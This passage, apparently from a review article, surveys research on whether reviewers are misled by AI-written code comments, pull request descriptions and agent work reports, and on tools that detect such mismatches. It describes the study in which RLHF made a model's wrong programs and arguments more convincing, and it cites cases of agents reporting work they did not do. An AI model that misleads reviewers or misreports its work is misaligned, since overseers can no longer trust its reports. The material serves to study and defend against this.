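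*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this check. Its system builds a rationale for the repair from the reported problem and the agent's work record, without seeing the finished patch, so it can't use the code to fill gaps in the argument. It then compares the rationale with the patch. If nothing in the record supports a change to the test limit, the change should stand out, and the reviewer can ask whoever set the original limit about it.

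## Experiments on programmers who read generated explanations

A false or incomplete explanation does no harm if the reader checks the code carefully anyway. Researchers can test whether readers do this by showing them the same code with different explanations.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition doesn't hold. An assertion for the retry function might check that it never made more than three tries. Some researchers want language models to write assertions so that people can review a short rule instead of a whole function.

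### One function and five kinds of comment

Each participant judged ten items. Each item contained a short function with its docstring, an assertion about the function's result and usually a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume the function was right and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. They also rated how much of the behaviour the assertion covered, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 5.

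The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a set of small exercises for testing language models. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion counted as correct if it never rejected a right result, even if it accepted some wrong ones.

One function takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it returns a single 1. The correct assertion checks that every returned value is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. The incorrect assertion amounts to these instructions:

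1. Go through the first list one value at a time.
2. Keep each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result.
3. Sort the values you kept. If they differ from the function's result, raise an error.

The assertion mishandles repeats, although the words "exactly once" seem to cover them. In the example, step 2 keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result. Step 3 then compares 1, 1 with 1 and rejects a right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right, the largest gap for any function.

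The comments came in four kinds, and a fifth group of items had no comment. These are the comments for the correct assertion, in simpler words:

| Kind of comment | What it describes | Difference from the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned value is in both lists, and the result is sorted without repeats. | None |
| Over-specified | The same, and each value appears exactly once in each list. | Adds a condition |
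| Under-specified | Every returned value is in both lists, and the result is sorted. | Leaves out "without repeats" |
| Incorrect | The result contains every value that the lists share. | Adds one condition and leaves out others |

The researchers graded each comment against the assertion, not the function, so an exact comment on a wrong assertion accurately describes a wrong rule. The "incorrect" comment in the table is true of the function, which returns every shared value, but the assertion doesn't check for this. Someone who compared the comment only with the function would find nothing wrong.

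### Half of the wrong assertions got through

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

The participants could tell correct assertions from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting them. They caught half of the wrong assertions, as a coin toss would, but they judged about 62% of all assertions to be correct. Someone who accepted assertions at random at that rate would catch only 38% of the wrong ones.

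Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong, and whether the assertions were correct or incorrect. Response time was slightly more informative. Participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Programming experience, Python skill and previous use of language models didn't predict accuracy.

This result has a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments, and analysed the difference between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing how large it was. The result would be more convincing if it were repeated in an experiment planned to test for it.

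### Comments that leave out a condition

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments brought no significant improvement over having no comment, whether the assertion was right or wrong. The experiment gives no support for the idea that a mistake is easier to spot in a plain English sentence than in dense code. Participants also spent the longest on items with exact comments, about 115 seconds compared with 94 for items without a comment.

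Participants were less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). For example, if accuracy were 67% with exact comments, that ratio would put it at 54% with under-specified ones. Participants were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

The accuracy result compares incomplete comments with exact ones, while the confidence result compares them with no comment. Accuracy was also lower with incomplete comments than with none (54.3% versus 62.7%), but the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. With roughly 140 judgments for each kind of comment, a gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an incomplete comment is worse than no comment.

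Comments that left something out did significant harm, but plainly wrong comments did not. Wrong comments may still be harmful, since the experiment may have been too small to detect their effect. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about pull request descriptions that understate the scope of a change. Readers may notice a false statement when the code contradicts it, but an incomplete description gives them no such signal.

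The accuracy result is also statistically fragile. When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for this, arguing that each of their main statistical models estimated all its effects together. With just two comparisons, the threshold would be 0.025 and the accuracy result would no longer be significant. The confidence result would remain significant with up to nine comparisons.

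The functions were small and self-contained, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the extra comments they needed. They argue that the model's age matters little because they were studying people. That is reasonable when measuring the effect of a given bad comment, since they chose the bad comments deliberately. But their experiment can't show how often current models write such comments, or whether mistakes in newer models' more polished text are harder to notice.

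Two other features of the design limit what the experiment can show about code review. Every item included the function's docstring, so the "no comment" items still had some explanatory text. Participants also knew that the function was correct, whereas a pull request reviewer has to find out whether it is.

### Starting from the prose

To see how people reached their judgments, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 responses, the participant mainly began with the docstring or comment and then looked in the code for what it had led them to expect. Participants began with the code in 7 responses and went back and forth between the two in 10, and the remaining 2 responses were unclear.

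The most useful way to catch a wrong assertion is to find a case where it fails, as the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 do above. Participants used such a case in 18 of the 29 responses where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those they already suspected a problem and were using the case to confirm it. Someone who sees no problem at first may never look for a failing case. One participant said of an assertion that seemed correct to him, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

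Many participants compared the assertion with the documentation one condition at a time, which works well when a condition is missing. For example, one function had to check that three numbers were all integers, and participants quickly noticed that the wrong assertion didn't check this. The method works badly for the shared-values example because the wrong assertion has something that seems to match each part of the docstring. It sorts, checks both lists, and contains a test for "exactly once".

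The same habit could explain the harm from incomplete comments. A reader who checks each phrase of an incomplete comment against the code finds that they all match and feels reassured, but never looks for the condition the comment left out. The think-aloud sessions didn't test this explanation, because every comment in them was exact.

In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 20 computer science students reading short Java programs. The students mostly looked at the code before the comments. Layout may affect what people read first, because the comments stood to the right of individual lines and the researchers had removed the descriptions that normally come at the top. A pull request description comes before the diff, which is closer to the arrangement in the assertion experiment.

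### Code that seems easier to understand

Comments can make code feel clearer without helping people understand it. In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, Börstler and Paech (2016) gave 104 students five pieces of Java code. Each student saw some with good comments, some with bad comments and some with none inside the code. The good comments explained the purpose of the code, and the bad ones only repeated what it did. Students rated how readable each piece was, then saw it again with gaps and filled in the missing code.

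Students rated the code with good comments as the most readable and the code without comments as the least, but they scored between 43% and 45% on the missing code whichever version they had read. For some pieces of code, the version with bad comments got the highest readability rating, so students may have been responding partly to the presence of comments rather than their content. None of the bad comments was false, so the experiment didn't directly test drift. Students also had unlimited time, which may have hidden some of the benefit of good comments.

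The result may not generalize either. FORRT, which records attempts to repeat published experiments, lists a 2024 replication by Sampaio and Sampaio as failed, although they did find that comprehension differed between the versions of the comments.

One reason for such disagreement may be that the effect depends on the code. In the eye-tracking study, all the comments were accurate, and two members of the team had reviewed them. With comments, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 100% for a program that lists prime numbers, but fell from 70% to 30% for one that finds a peak in a list. Only 20 students took part, divided between the two versions of each program, so each change reflects about four people. Overall, students said the comments helped them, but their results didn't consistently improve.

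For reviewers, this means that "the description made the change easy to follow" is poor evidence that they understood the change.

### Comments and the decision to use code

Comments can also affect whether people use the code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem on their own. They then gave each programmer a GPT-4 solution, with or without comments, and let them revise their work. They measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled GPT-4's, which is more reliable than asking people whether they would use it.

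Programmers who saw comments adopted more of the code (p = 0.027), and those with more expertise were no less affected. The effect was small. The published statistics imply that comments and expertise together explained less than 5% of the variation in adoption.

All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so adopting more of them was a good decision, and the experiment doesn't show that comments mislead people. It would be worrying if comments also led people to adopt more faulty code, but Li and colleagues leave that question to future studies.

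*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment, which includes a case where the code was faulty and the comment was false. In that case, 17 people chose among five AI-written programs, all of them wrong. Each program was supposed to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, in a tie, return the pair that came first alphabetically.

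One participant chose a solution that began with a comment saying it resolved ties alphabetically. The comment was false when it was written, because the code didn't do this. The participant ran the solution once, didn't notice that two pairs were tied, and submitted it as correct. When asked about the choice, they gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason.

However, the comment may not have caused the mistake. Two other participants also accepted a solution that handled ties wrongly, and the researchers don't report that either of them relied on a comment. One hadn't run the code. Measuring the comment's effect would require a comparison with people who saw the same code without it.

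The experiment's main purpose was to test a possible remedy, an editor that showed the value of each variable beside the code as it ran. None of the eight participants who used it submitted a wrong answer to this problem without realising it, compared with three of the nine who used an ordinary editor. The numbers are too small to rule out chance (p = 0.206). Still, such a display could help with false comments in particular, because it puts evidence of the program's behaviour next to the comment's claim.

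### Training that made wrong programs more convincing

Some of the concern about persuasive but wrong output comes from an older experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people can't always tell good answers from bad ones, a model could learn to produce answers that seem right even when they are wrong.

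In the programming part of the experiment, ten students had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. They accepted as correct 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before its extra training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, although the model had become no better at the task. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

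These programs came without explanations, so persuasive text can't account for the change. The trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made the logic harder to follow. The students then relied more on their own simple tests. The wrong programs often passed these, as would be expected from a model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose that reward to imitate how students judged programs.

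In a separate part of the experiment that did involve explanations, the model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each one. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward system and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments.

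There are serious doubts about whether normal training would produce these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The system that scored its answers didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

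Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one version of the question task, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the programming task, but found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. That code also limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

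They didn't rerun the tests on people, so their criticism doesn't change how often the students accepted wrong programs. It does weaken the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. The experiment still shows that people who can run a program and have ten minutes to examine it may accept it when it is wrong.

### The missing test of pull request descriptions

None of these experiments shows whether a false or incomplete pull request description makes reviewers miss bugs, which is the central question for code review. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the description of a change and counted the bugs reviewers found.

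*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) comes close to testing how the description of a code change affects reviewers. Each participant reviewed nine pull requests with help from an AI reviewer, whose output came in three versions with different amounts of explanation. The researchers varied what the AI reviewer wrote about each change but did not vary the description that came with the change.

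Studies of real projects, such as the analysis of about 80,000 pull requests by Pirouzkhah and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of a description on its readers, because whoever writes the code usually also decides what the description says. For example, pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code are accepted less often, but the reason may be the code rather than the mismatch.

The experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would plant a bug in a realistic change and give every reviewer the same diff. They would randomly assign each reviewer an accurate, incomplete or false description, or none at all. For the retry function, the diff could raise the limit from three tries to five and also make the function return an old saved answer after the last timeout. The accurate description would mention both changes, and the incomplete one only the new limit. The researchers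 would record how many reviewers reported the problem with old answers and how long they took.

The experiment would also need changes without bugs, to test whether a bad description leads reviewers to raise false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of reviewers who find the bug, it would need nearly 400 independent reviews for each of the two descriptions compared. Most of the experiments above collected far fewer, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have done it.

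## What reviewers say they rely on

Experiments show how people judge code on tasks researchers chose, while interviews and surveys cover ordinary work, where reviewers decide what to read and when to stop.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the interviewees were mostly experienced people with generous access to tools.

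### Oversight before, during and after the work

The developers described four kinds of oversight, and each involves different texts.

| Kind of oversight | What the developer does | What the developer reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Sets limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | Instruction file and settings |
| Planning with the agent | Agrees on an approach and splits the job into small tasks | Plan |
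| Monitoring | Watches the agent work and interrupts it if necessary | Action log and written reasoning |
| Review afterwards | Checks the result and asks for repairs | Diff, test results and summary of changes |

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so longer tasks might need more monitoring. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the work afterwards, which could be repetitive. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

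### Shortcuts in review

Reading all the code was often too slow, so many of the developers relied on something easier to check. Some treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, although an agent writes its plan before the code and may not follow it. A plan for the retry function might include a test against a server that times out, but the developer would still have to make sure the agent wrote that test.

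Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the designers wanted. That condition isn't met when an agent writes both the code and the tests and nobody examines the tests, since model-written tests can enforce a fault instead of revealing it.

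Summaries mattered most to developers who skimmed. They glanced over the agent's account of what it had changed and why, and the names of the functions it had added. For large pull requests, one developer asked an agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code, to check that the main parts were connected properly. Like a summary, a diagram made by an agent can fail to match the code.

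Developers also trusted agents more when they themselves knew less. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Seventeen interviews can show that such habits exist and why people adopt them, but not how common they are.

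### Two papers, one group of respondents

Two 2026 papers by Rahman, Alam and two colleagues report survey answers from a much larger group. *Plausible Is Not Enough* examines what evidence reviewers want before they approve a change, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how they decide which AI-written pull requests deserve their time.

The papers almost certainly use the same sample, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both report 261 responses, of which the researchers kept 239, from 31 countries. They also share the same recruitment method, number of respondents from each leading country and ethics approval number.

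Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The researchers found about 3,900 email addresses through open-source projects and also advertised on LinkedIn, so most of the people they could have reached didn't answer. Those who did may have had stronger opinions or more experience with agents than those who didn't.

### What respondents want before they approve

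Respondents answered many of the questions twice, first about pull requests written by people and then about ones written mainly by AI. This compares each person with themselves, so a generally strict reviewer doesn't distort the result. But the two versions appeared on the same page, always in that order, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the difference.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
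|---|---|---|
| Approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves on the strength of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing because tests are missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Stops reviewing because it is unclear who is responsible | 14.6% | 29.3% |

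The drop for explanations could be due to chance or to a difference in the survey's wording. The option for human-written changes was the author's explanation, while the option for AI-written changes was the description or an explanation from the person who had prompted the AI.

Survey respondents were less willing to accept tests as sufficient proof for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but they were more likely to use tests. To check difficult logic, 65% would run or inspect the tests for AI-written code, compared with 52% for human-written code. Respondents were stricter than the interviewees who took a passing test as proof, possibly because the interviewees were mostly checking work they had given to an agent themselves, while the survey asked about pull requests in general.

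Many respondents did not apply the stricter standards. About half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change, and 35% trusted AI-written code at least as much as human-written code before reading it.

Missing tests and logic that reviewers couldn't follow were common reasons to stop for both human-written and AI-written code. Unclear responsibility was the only reason that was clearly more common for AI-written code. One respondent explained that with such code "there's no author intent to appeal to". Respondents so wanted different information at the start. A clear statement of intent was the most popular request for both kinds of change, but it fell from 70% for human-written changes to 48% for AI-written ones, while requests for a summary of which parts AI had generated rose from 12% to 36%.

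If the automatic checks passed, 67% of respondents would probably accept an AI-written documentation update without further explanation, compared with 20% for a refactoring that was supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. An incorrect README is less likely to break a program than a faulty refactoring, but ordinary automatic checks don't test whether its sentences are true, so a false statement could get through with little scrutiny.

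### Mistakes that nobody can report

Surveys are a good way to learn about reviewers' habits, demands and trust, which a project's records often don't capture. They can't show whether anyone was misled, because a reviewer who approved the retry function based on a false docstring, and never found out, would have no mistake to report.

Respondents may also have described how they would like to review rather than how they do. More than half said they approve AI-written changes mainly after reasoning through the critical cases. Yet *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found visible human participation in only 15.9% of agents' pull requests in popular projects. The two figures don't directly contradict, because maintainers can read code without commenting, and the survey reached different people. Some respondents came from the same collection of projects, but the survey's researchers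 contacted only people there who had posted at least one review comment, which excluded maintainers who merge changes without commenting.

The interviewees' shortcuts are more believable in this respect, since people have little reason to invent habits that make them look careless.

### What developers value and what gets merged

Pirouzkhah and colleagues compared developers' opinions, taken from 57 valid survey responses, with the outcomes of about 80,000 pull requests. The pull requests came from a 2019 archive, so they predate coding agents. The researchers used a language model to identify what each description contained, then estimated how each element was related to merging, allowing for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience.

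| Element of the description | How often developers found it important | Share of pull requests | Odds ratio for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | Most often | 55% | 1.01 |
| Link to a related issue | Most often | 45% | 1.09 |
| Explanation of the code | Moderately often | 55% | 1.21 |
| Explanation of the tests | Moderately often | 14% | 1.01 |
| Type of feedback wanted | Among the least often | 16% | 1.72 |

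Only the results for code explanations and requested feedback were statistically significant. For the retry function, a request for feedback might be "Please check whether five tries could overload the service."

The paper describes pull requests with such a request as up to 72% more likely to be merged, but 72% is the increase in the odds, not the probability. If maintainers merged 80% of pull requests without a request, an odds ratio of 1.72 would mean they merged 87% of those with one. The request may not be the cause of the difference, because an author who asks a precise question may also be more willing to answer comments and revise the code.

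Despite these results, developers may still be right to value a statement of purpose. They said that descriptions help them understand changes, navigate complex code and look up past decisions, none of which has to raise the merge rate. A clear description is useful even when it helps a reviewer see that a change is a bad idea and reject it. Developers also valued the reason for a change highly, but the researchers dropped it from the merge analysis because the language model was right only 30% of the time when it labelled a description as giving a reason.

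### Why a faster review is not a better one

Watanabe and colleagues compared five coding agents and found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and completion. They suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change sooner, but acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could also explain the result.

The evidence that a description's structure affects how reviewers respond is weak. Only Codex used headings and lists frequently, so the comparison is largely between Codex and the other agents. Codex also made smaller changes, split into fewer commits. Devin's pull requests received quick responses too, although its descriptions had little structure. The agent explained only about 2% of the variation in the time to the first comment, and most pull requests received no human comment.

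Even if structure speeds up reviews, their speed isn't evidence of their quality. Codex's pull requests typically stayed open for only about a minute. Some developers may have checked the change before opening the pull request, and others may not have checked it at all, but the recorded time is the same either way.

Suppose a change makes the retry function return an old cached response after the last timeout. One reviewer reads a tidy description that doesn't mention this and approves the change in two minutes. Another spends 20 minutes on the code and finds the problem. The first review would look more efficient in a study that measured only time.

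Slower reviews can also be a sign that reviewers are paying attention. In Pirouzkhah and colleagues' data, pull requests that asked for specific feedback waited longer for a first response, took longer to close and received more comments, but maintainers were more likely to merge them.

### Whether to read the description first

Some reviewers consider a good description essential because they have so many changes to review. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57% required a clear description or statement of intent before starting on an AI-written pull request. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 65%, followed by large size and missing tests at 51% each. Someone with 20 pull requests waiting can't study every diff to decide which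 deserve attention. A diff also can't show whether anyone wanted a change, such as raising a limit from three tries to five.

The opposite approach is to read the diff and tests first and the description last. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Rahman and colleagues also asked people to rank eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. Understanding the intent from the description ranked first for human-written changes but fourth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking tests and looking at the surrounding code. Because the ranking is by time spent, it doesn't show that respondents leave the description until last.

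Most of the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' think-aloud study started with the prose description. The argument for reading it first is that it tells reviewers what to look for, but doing so may also make omissions easier to miss.

Long descriptions also take time to read, which offsets some of the time they save. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 with the same number written without an agent. The median description was 355 words long for the pull requests written with Claude Code and 56 for the others. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read 20 descriptions of the first length and five minutes to read 20 of the second. Agents' descriptions may have changed since then.

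A description is useful for choosing what to review and for learning what a change is meant to do, but it is poor evidence that the code does it. If a person wrote the original request, a reviewer can learn the purpose from that, read the diff and tests, and then check the description against them. In the retry function example, the reviewer would have noticed both the higher limit and the old saved answer before reading the description, and would see that it mentioned only the limit. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for changes that could do serious damage. No experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers find more faults when they read the description last.

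## Automatic checks of text against code and work records

Reviewers often don't have time to read the code first and then check the description against it, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. Their four main methods each compare the text with something different. Suppose the docstring of the retry function still reads "at most three times", but the loop now tries five times.

| Method | What it compares the text with | How it could check "at most three times" |
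|---|---|---|
| Rules drawn from comments | The code, on a few topics | Compare the number with the loop's limit, if someone has written a rule about tries |
| Models trained on code changes | The latest edit | Predict whether changing 3 to 5 made the sentence false |
| Tests written from the comment | The running program | Make every try time out and count the tries |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | The work record | Look for a test in which the function stopped after three tries |

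### Rules drawn from comments

The oldest method turns a comment into a rule that software can check. iComment, from 2007, combined simple language processing with code analysis to find code that broke the rules in its comments about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. @tComment, from 2012, searched the descriptions of Java methods for statements about null, a value that marks the absence of an object. If an error was documented for a null input, the tool ran the method on randomly generated inputs to check whether the error occurred.

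Each tool covers only its own topic, so neither could check a claim about the number of tries. Random inputs can also miss the rare case that a comment describes. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, tried to include @tComment in a comparison but had trouble running it because its last update was eight years old. Rules are still used for pull requests, as in Gong and colleagues' mismatch score.

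### Models trained on code changes

Researchers train newer detectors on past edits. They collect changes to Java methods from public projects and automatically label the old comment inconsistent if the developer rewrote it along with the code, and consistent otherwise.

The best recent result comes from Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*. Their detector works in four steps:

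1. Compare the old and new code, and mark each piece as added, deleted, replaced or kept.
2. Put the removed code and the new code into separate groups.
3. Give a small language model both groups, the marked edit and the old comment.
4. Have the model estimate the probability that the comment no longer fits.

In the retry function, the removed code contains 3 and the new code contains 5, so the word "three" in the docstring matches only the removed code.

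On the CCIBench test set, the detector had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 93.4%, compared with 89.5% for the earlier system described in *CCISolver*. It also beat three fine-tuned models about sixty times its size. Without the marked edits, its F1 score fell to 90.2%.

One weakness of this method is that the labels can be wrong. *CCISolver* reviewed 600 comments that an older dataset, JITData, labelled as inconsistent, and found that 45.7% still fitted the code. Developers had usually rewritten these comments to add or remove information. The paper's own dataset, CCIBench, filters out trivial edits and keeps the cases that at least two of three language models classified as real inconsistencies.

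Nguyen and colleagues' detector also has an F1 score of 90.9% on JITData. If nearly half of the dataset's "inconsistent" labels are wrong, recognising false comments isn't enough to score that highly. The detector must also have learned which code changes lead developers to rewrite a comment for other reasons.

The method also assumes that the comment was true before the edit, so it isn't designed to find text that was false when written. Accuracy drops sharply without an earlier version of the code to compare. On JITData, where guessing would be right half the time, an earlier detector, Deep-JIT, was right 82% of the time when given the edit but at most 65% when given only the current code. *DocChecker* (Dau, Guo and Bui, 2023) raised accuracy without the edit to 72.3%.

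### Tests written from a comment

Kang and colleagues studied new comments, where there was no edit to learn from. They had three language models write comments for 180 Java methods and checked all 540 by hand. At least one false statement appeared in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments, a third of GPT-3.5's and half of those by StarCoder, an open model. These models are several generations old.

The researchers then tried nine existing measures on 141 of GPT-3.5's comments. These included detectors trained on code changes, measures of text similarity and asking GPT-3.5 itself. None gave significantly different results for accurate and inaccurate comments.

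Their own method tests what the comment claims:

1. Give GPT-3.5 the comment and the method's name and inputs, but not its code.
2. Ask for a list of claims in the form "when this happens, the method does that".
3. Ask for three tests of each claim, with some existing tests as examples.
4. Run the tests and count the passes and failures.

Hiding the code keeps the tests from confirming whatever the code does. According to a generated comment in the charting library JFreeChart, a method returns null for an unknown column. When a test looked up a column called "UnknownCol", it got an error instead. A developer who sees this test knows which sentence is wrong and can reproduce the problem.

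The tests aren't perfect, so a failure is only evidence that the comment is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *q* the chance if it isn't. Then, if the tests are independent:

```
odds that the comment is accurate =
    odds before testing * (p / q)^passes * ((1 - p) / (1 - q))^failures
```

If *p* is 80% and *q* is 60%, for example, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.33 and each failure halves them. In the experiment, the method worked best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass. A comment with one false statement among several true ones passes most of its tests, so the number of passes is weak evidence of whether the comment is accurate.

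The method's AUC was about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A cut-off that removed 46% of the inaccurate comments also removed 28% of the accurate ones. Some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the comment, such as a missing file. One comment was a warning that developers might remove a method in a future version, and GPT-3.5 wrote a test that passed only if the method did nothing. Newer models would probably write better tests.

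These figures leave out comments that misstated the developers' intentions, which tests can't check. One comment allowed any compression method on a list, but the developers supported only four of them, a limit that the code didn't show.

### Commit messages and review comments

A simpler approach is to give a language model the text and the diff and ask whether they match. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models this way on 52,127 commits. In 19,967 of these, Claude Sonnet 4 had edited the commit message to make it false, for example by naming the wrong file, changing "add" to "remove", inventing a feature or giving the wrong purpose.

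The paper reports an average recall of 85.95%, a precision of 80.28% and a specificity (the share of accurate messages that the models accepted) of 63.8%. The recall and specificity appear to be swapped. Accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of false and accurate messages. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the paper gives a recall of 89.46%, a specificity of 73.05% and an accuracy of 83.18%. Since 38% of the messages were false, that recall and specificity would give an accuracy of 79.3%. Swapping them gives 83.2%, which matches the reported accuracy, and swapping also produces a match for each of the other five models.

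The models therefore probably caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 14% of the accurate ones. This fits the paper's finding that all six models misjudged the same 1,507 commits, 1,272 of which had false messages.

The models were best at detecting a wrong file, component or operation, and worst at detecting a wrong purpose, which a diff often doesn't show.

*HalluJudge* applies the same idea to review comments written by AI at the software company Atlassian. People judged that the diff didn't support 32 of 143 comments (22%). The best automatic result, an F1 score of 0.85, came from Gemini 3 when it was told to look for evidence for and against each comment before deciding. Using a direct request instead gave a score of 0.82 and cost less than a cent per comment.

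The researchers also compared the judges' decisions with developers' reactions to 557 comments. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 66% of all the comments and to 67% to 72% of those the judges accepted, depending on the judge. The judges also rejected 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked, some of which may have relied on knowledge of the project that wasn't in the diff. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the judges' decisions and developers' reactions were well aligned. A thumbs-up doesn't prove that a comment is correct, but a team that used such a judge as a filter could lose many useful comments.

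### Claims compared with the work record

A diff can't show whether an agent ran the test it reported. For claims like this, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a work report with the work record:

1. Give the model the complete report, along with the conversation and tool outputs that preceded it. Leave out everything that came later, such as a user's complaint.
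2. Have the model pick out each claim that it can check.
3. Have it compare each claim with the record. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error that the researchers had found in real sessions, such as treating a limited test as proof that a feature works.
4. Have it label each claim as supported or unsupported, with the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared this with a plain request to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods had access to the same records. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

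| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Plain request | 78.75% | 59.71% |

The claims that only FaithDetector caught included the "infinite scroll" that was really a "Load more" button. The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's instructions helped. A request for "any" unsupported claims may also lead a model to stop after finding a few, whereas FaithDetector has to judge every claim it identifies.

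In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged the agent's claim that the command `npm install` had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted the claim because creating this file is a normal effect of the command. A team that required more evidence might have wanted the alarm.

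FaithDetector can't settle a claim if the record lacks the evidence. The researchers left such claims out of the test, so it may be less accurate in everyday use. They also warn that their own labels may share some of its errors. FaithDetector still did much better than the older model judges in Advani's study, which could barely distinguish false successes from real ones.

### When false claims are rare

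Based on the published rates, about a fifth of the claims in FaithDetector's test were unsupported (484 of 2,356). The detector caught 421 of these and wrongly flagged 42 of the other 1,872 claims, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%.

Suppose agents improve until only 2% of their claims are unsupported. Of 10,000 claims, 200 would then be unsupported and 9,800 supported. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, FaithDetector would catch 174 of the 200 and raise about 220 false alarms. Its precision would be 174 out of 394, or 44%. In general:

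```
precision = share * recall
            / (share * recall + (1 - share) * false-alarm rate)
```

Here, *share* is the proportion of claims or comments that are really wrong. The table applies the formula to three detectors.

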